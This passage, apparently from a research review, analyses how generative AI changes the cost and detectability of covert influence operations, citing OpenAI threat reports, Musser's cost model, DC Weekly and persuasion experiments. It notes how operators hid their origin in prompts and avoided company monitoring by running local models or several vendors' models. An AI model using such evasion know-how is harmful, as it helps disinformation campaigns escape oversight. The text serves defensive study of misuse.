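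TeleTwin is a simulated version of the same network, in which an LLM writes the posts of 100 channels. Comparing meaning barely worked there, because the innocent simulated channels already resembled one another about 40 times as much as real channels do. Antonakaki and Ioannidis warn that campaigns may therefore become harder to detect as more ordinary users write with AI. Some innocent simulated channels also repeated a campaign's claim after seeing it, and the software flagged several of them as part of the campaign. The software could make the same mistake with real people whom a campaign has persuaded.

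### Records held by AI companies

Coordination becomes visible only once the posts are public. An AI company can act earlier because it sees the requests, but a model can refuse only what looks harmful at the time. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that much of the text they requested could seem harmless or was not necessarily misleading. For example, a request for the Twitter biography of a right-wing resident of some town doesn't show what the account is for.

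The refusals in the study were also erratic. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mistral each refused one of the 50 harmless election questions but none of the 2,200 disinformation requests. The three models that refused most often were more likely to do so when the MP was a woman or belonged to Labour. Better training could fix some of this, but no amount of training will let a model detect what someone plans to do with an innocent-looking paragraph. A company can learn more by reviewing all the requests made from an account over time.

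In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described a group of ChatGPT accounts that promoted the "International Burke Institute", a supposed community of experts based in Israel. The users wrote their prompts in Russian but mostly asked for comments in English, and they told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clues that they were Russian. They also disguised their location, since OpenAI does not allow access from Russia. Any one of the comments might have passed as human on social media, but OpenAI could see the deception in the prompts.

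Other clues had little to do with AI. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from work published elsewhere, some with the wrong author's name attached. One piece on migration carried the name and photograph of an Australian food scientist. An article about Germany mentioned the "Svetofor coalition", apparently a machine translation of the Russian for "traffic light", the nickname of a German coalition. An AI detector would have been little help with the copied articles because people had written them.

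The operation had achieved little when OpenAI banned the accounts. Its posts typically got few views, though its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

Some operators have exposed themselves by using ChatGPT for office work. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who wanted help planning a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user had also asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations, which gave OpenAI evidence of a much larger effort to suppress dissent. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes people who ran fake American and Chinese immigrant personas and had ChatGPT polish work reports that discussed their security precautions.

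These cases probably give too favourable a picture, since careful operators are less likely to appear in such reports. The records are also incomplete. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators seldom keep to one platform and sometimes use several companies' models, so each company may see only part of an operation. Links between operations can also be hard to prove. In one investigation, OpenAI found an account sharing images that an earlier Chinese operation had used, but did not consider this enough to establish a connection. If operators run a downloaded model on their own computers, as Williams and colleagues did with five of theirs, no AI company has a record of the prompts. Investigators then have to rely on the accounts' public activity and whatever the platforms know about them.

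## What AI text does to the cost of an influence operation

Williams and colleagues estimate that hired writers would charge about $4,500 a month for ten propaganda articles a day. Google's Gemini could write the same amount for $0.30 (15,000 times cheaper) and Llama 3 for $9 (500 times cheaper). The claim in the paper's abstract that LLMs can supply disinformation "at far lower costs than traditional methods" rests on this comparison. It covers only the writing of news articles, and Williams and colleagues call it simplified.

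### Where the figures come from

The human price of $15 an article comes from *The Fake News Machine*, a 2017 report by Gu, Kropotov and Yarochkin for the security company Trend Micro on services that propagandists can hire. One Chinese content-marketing service charged 100 renminbi, then about $15, for an article of 500 to 800 words. The Gemini price is what Google charges software developers to use the model through its paid interface. The Llama 3 price is the cost of renting a machine powerful enough to run the model while it writes. Smaller models can run on an ordinary personal computer, at an extra cost that may be close to zero.

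One Chinese firm's price from 2017 is a weak guide to what a campaign in Britain would have paid in 2024. Someone who could write convincingly about British politics would probably have charged more, which would make the ratio even larger. The $15 is also the price of a full article, but participants in the study read only two-sentence openings, so the humanness scores don't show whether full articles would pass as human writing.

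A bigger problem is that writing is only a small part of the cost. The same Chinese service charged $72 to $189 to place an article on ten websites, depending on the type of site. Adding $15 for writing would have brought the total to $87 to $204 per article, so free writing would have saved only 7 to 17%. BBC News' *Prices for fake news campaigns revealed* reports Trend Micro's estimate that a year-long campaign would cost about $400,000, including fake profiles, writing and distribution. Ten articles a day at $15 each would cost about $55,000 a year, or 14% of that.

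### What a usable post costs

The comparison also assumes that an operator can use whatever the model writes. If a person checks each draft first, the cost depends on how many drafts they reject:

cost per usable post = (cost of generating a draft + cost of reviewing it) ÷ share of drafts that are usable

Humanness affects the last term because a covert campaign can't use drafts that readers would easily recognise as AI-written. It also can't use refusals, or drafts that get local details wrong or miss the point.

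As an invented example, suppose a worker who earns $10 an hour can either write 10 posts in that time, at $1 each, or review 60 AI drafts, at about $0.17 each. Generating each draft adds very little to that cost.

| Share of drafts that are usable | Cost per usable post | Compared with writing by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.67 | 67% more |
| 17% | $1.00 | the same |
| 25% | $0.67 | 33% less |
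| 50% | $0.33 | 67% less |
| 75% | $0.22 | 78% less |
| 100% | $0.17 | 83% less |

Using AI costs the same as having a worker write the posts when one draft in six is usable, because the worker can review six drafts in the time it takes to write one post. Even if every draft is usable, posts become only six times cheaper, not 15,000 times. Switching to a cheaper model would save little, since nearly all the remaining cost is the reviewer's time. To save much more, the operator would have to review faster or stop reviewing.

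The share of a model's texts that an operator could use depends on the operator's standards, so it can differ from the model's humanness, which is an average over all its texts. If an operator wanted only texts that at least 75% of readers took for human, 19% of Llama 3's would qualify. At the invented wages, each of those would cost $0.88, hardly cheaper than writing by hand. But few operators would need to be so strict, because plenty of human-written posts would probably fail the same standard and people scrolling through social media are not usually looking for AI.

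### Musser's estimates

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, did this calculation with figures from real operations. In Musser's model, using AI with human review is cheaper than writing by hand when:

(w ÷ (α × L) + IC) ÷ p < w ÷ L

Here w is the hourly wage, L is how many posts a person writes in an hour, and α is how many times faster they can review a draft than write a post. IC is the cost of generating a draft, and p is the usable share. Rearranging gives the share at which AI breaks even:

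p = 1/α + IC × L ÷ w

Musser took wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output of 5 to 25 posts an hour from news reports and job adverts about Russian troll farms. These figures put the average cost of a human-written post at $0.44. An AI draft cost about a cent to generate. Nobody had measured how quickly propagandists can review AI drafts, so Musser relied mainly on studies of programmers using AI assistants and assumed that reviewing was 2 to 10 times faster than writing.

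Over 10,000 random combinations of these values, AI broke even when 25% of its drafts were usable on average, with a 95% range of 12 to 51%. This average is higher than in the invented example partly because slow reviewing raises the threshold more than fast reviewing lowers it. A cost of even one cent per draft also matters when wages are this low.

AI cut the cost of each post by about two thirds when 75% of drafts were usable. That would save around $3 million over a campaign of 10 million tweets, though the 95% range runs from $430,000 to $9.4 million. Campaigns of this size are realistic for some governments. Musser estimates from data Twitter released that Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had each exceeded 10 million inauthentic tweets by the end of 2021.

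Without any review, AI posts would have been roughly 40 times cheaper than human ones at 2023 prices. Musser expected most operators to keep human reviewers, except those who only wanted to distract people and didn't care about the quality of each post. That assumption is less safe now, because newer models make fewer mistakes and an operator can also have a model check the drafts. The real saving may now be much closer to that 40-fold difference than to Musser's figure of two thirds.

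The same analysis suggests that AI companies can do little to make propaganda expensive. If a commercial model were the only one available and 75% of its drafts were usable, the company would have to detect misuse about once in every 25 outputs to make writing by hand cheaper. But if operators could download another model whose drafts were usable 70% of the time, monitoring could add at most about $740,000 to the cost of 10 million tweets before switching saved them money. Some may stay with the commercial model anyway. Musser points out that propagandists were slow to adopt deepfakes (realistic fake images and videos) and may care more about ease of use than about savings.

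### Accounts and distribution

Musser's estimates exclude the cost of running fake accounts, which may be higher than the cost of the text, although opening an account is cheap. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) introduces an index of what vendors charge to get a new account past a platform's text-message check. In the year to July 2025, the average price was $0.10 in the UK, $0.26 in the US and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers need photo ID. The UK price is less than a quarter of Musser's average for one human-written post.

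These prices cover only verification, which doesn't always work. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and over 90% with another. A new account also has no followers, and the platform may soon remove it. The index doesn't include the cost of building an audience or replacing lost accounts.

The researchers also looked at the price of account verification in the 30 days before 61 national elections between summer 2024 and summer 2025. It rose 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, but they found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram. Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so anyone posing as a local needs a local number, whereas a Facebook account from one country can easily post about an election in another. The researchers suspect influence operations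 caused the increases, but they can't tell from prices alone who was buying.

### Whether text was ever the constraint

Cheap text helps an operator only if a shortage of text was limiting the operation. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue that it wasn't. People could already make false claims at almost no cost, for example by taking a real photograph out of context. The University of Cambridge cites a 2022 study in which about ten euros bought 200 fake comments on a typical social media post, or five cents each.

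Simon and Altay argue that the main constraint is attention. Voters have limited time, and most get their political news from a few sources they trust. The people who read the most misinformation usually seek it out and already have plenty to choose from. Even messages that reach voters rarely change their minds. In one experiment that Simon and Altay describe, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months, with minimal effect.

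This argument applies better to attempts to change political loyalties than to the false voting date in the Vauxhall test, because someone can be firmly committed to a party and still be wrong about when to vote. Simon and Altay also accept that AI content could have more influence where people have little other information. In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*, submitted to a parliamentary committee in January 2025, Stockwell warns that local elections are more vulnerable than national ones, partly because fewer fact-checkers watch them.

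Evidence from the 2024 elections mostly supports the sceptics. According to the IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections*, a Turing Institute team found 16 confirmed viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes during the UK general election, and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. Stockwell reports no conclusive evidence that AI disinformation meaningfully affected any result that year. It was much less common than other misleading content, such as false statements by politicians and influencers, and people who watched deepfakes often already agreed with their message.

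A count of confirmed viral cases is a poor measure of covert AI text because it misses posts that pass as human, and a campaign can publish thousands of posts without any going viral. The low count is good evidence that AI didn't produce much viral election content, but weaker evidence about how much ordinary-looking text it produced.

### What volume and variety add

The most direct evidence on volume comes from DC Weekly, a fake American news site run by a Russian influence operation. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, compared its output before and after 20 September 2023, when its operators started using OpenAI's GPT-3. After that date, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier earlier months, on a wider range of topics. The researchers also showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine from both periods. Both sets made readers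 more likely to agree with the articles' main claims, and the AI-assisted articles were as credible as the earlier ones and not significantly less persuasive.

Before the switch to AI, however, the operators had copied stories almost word for word, mostly from the right-wing site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT, so their text was already nearly free. AI let them use more sources, including Fox News and Russian-language state media, and give each story the slant they wanted. Wack and colleagues don't know what production cost in either period, and they can't rule out that other things changed inside the operation at the same time.

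Most of the articles probably served to make DC Weekly look like a real newspaper. Among them, the site planted more than a dozen carefully invented stories, largely about corruption in Ukraine. One claimed that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media. The routine articles could help such a story spread even if they persuaded no one themselves. Cheap text also made it easier to start again after being caught. The BBC exposed DC Weekly in December 2023, and within months several similar sites appeared, posing as news outlets in other American cities.

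The operators seem to have limited human review. They used AI to score potential stories for importance, and some published articles still contained notes describing the political slant requested in the prompt. Limiting review probably saved them money, but it also gave researchers direct evidence of how they worked.

The variety of posts may matter as well as their number. In *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (2025), Dash, Xu and colleagues took copied posts from two real American campaigns, one claiming that the 2020 election was stolen and the other spreading a conspiracy theory about Covid-19. They had ChatGPT paraphrase the posts, then showed 1,200 people the copies, the paraphrases or control posts.

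Neither the copied posts nor the paraphrased ones significantly increased belief in the false claims across all participants. The paraphrased posts did make people think that more of the public agreed with the campaign's message, by an estimated 1.7 points. The estimate for the copied posts was 1.2 points, which was not reliably different from zero, and the difference between the two estimates was also too small to be reliable. The copied posts made people less willing to share the message, while the paraphrased ones had no detectable effect on sharing.

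These results are a reason to separate whether readers take a post for human writing from whether they believe it. Williams and colleagues studied only the first. In the experiment by Dash and colleagues, varied wording had a clearer effect on what people thought others believed than on what they believed themselves. The one sign of an effect on belief came from an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, in which the paraphrases increased belief in the exact claims more among Republicans than among Democrats.

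Most participants doubted the claims, and many had probably heard them before. The paraphrases affected perceived agreement more among people who were less familiar with the topic. Most voters would be similarly unfamiliar with a new rumour about a local voting date.
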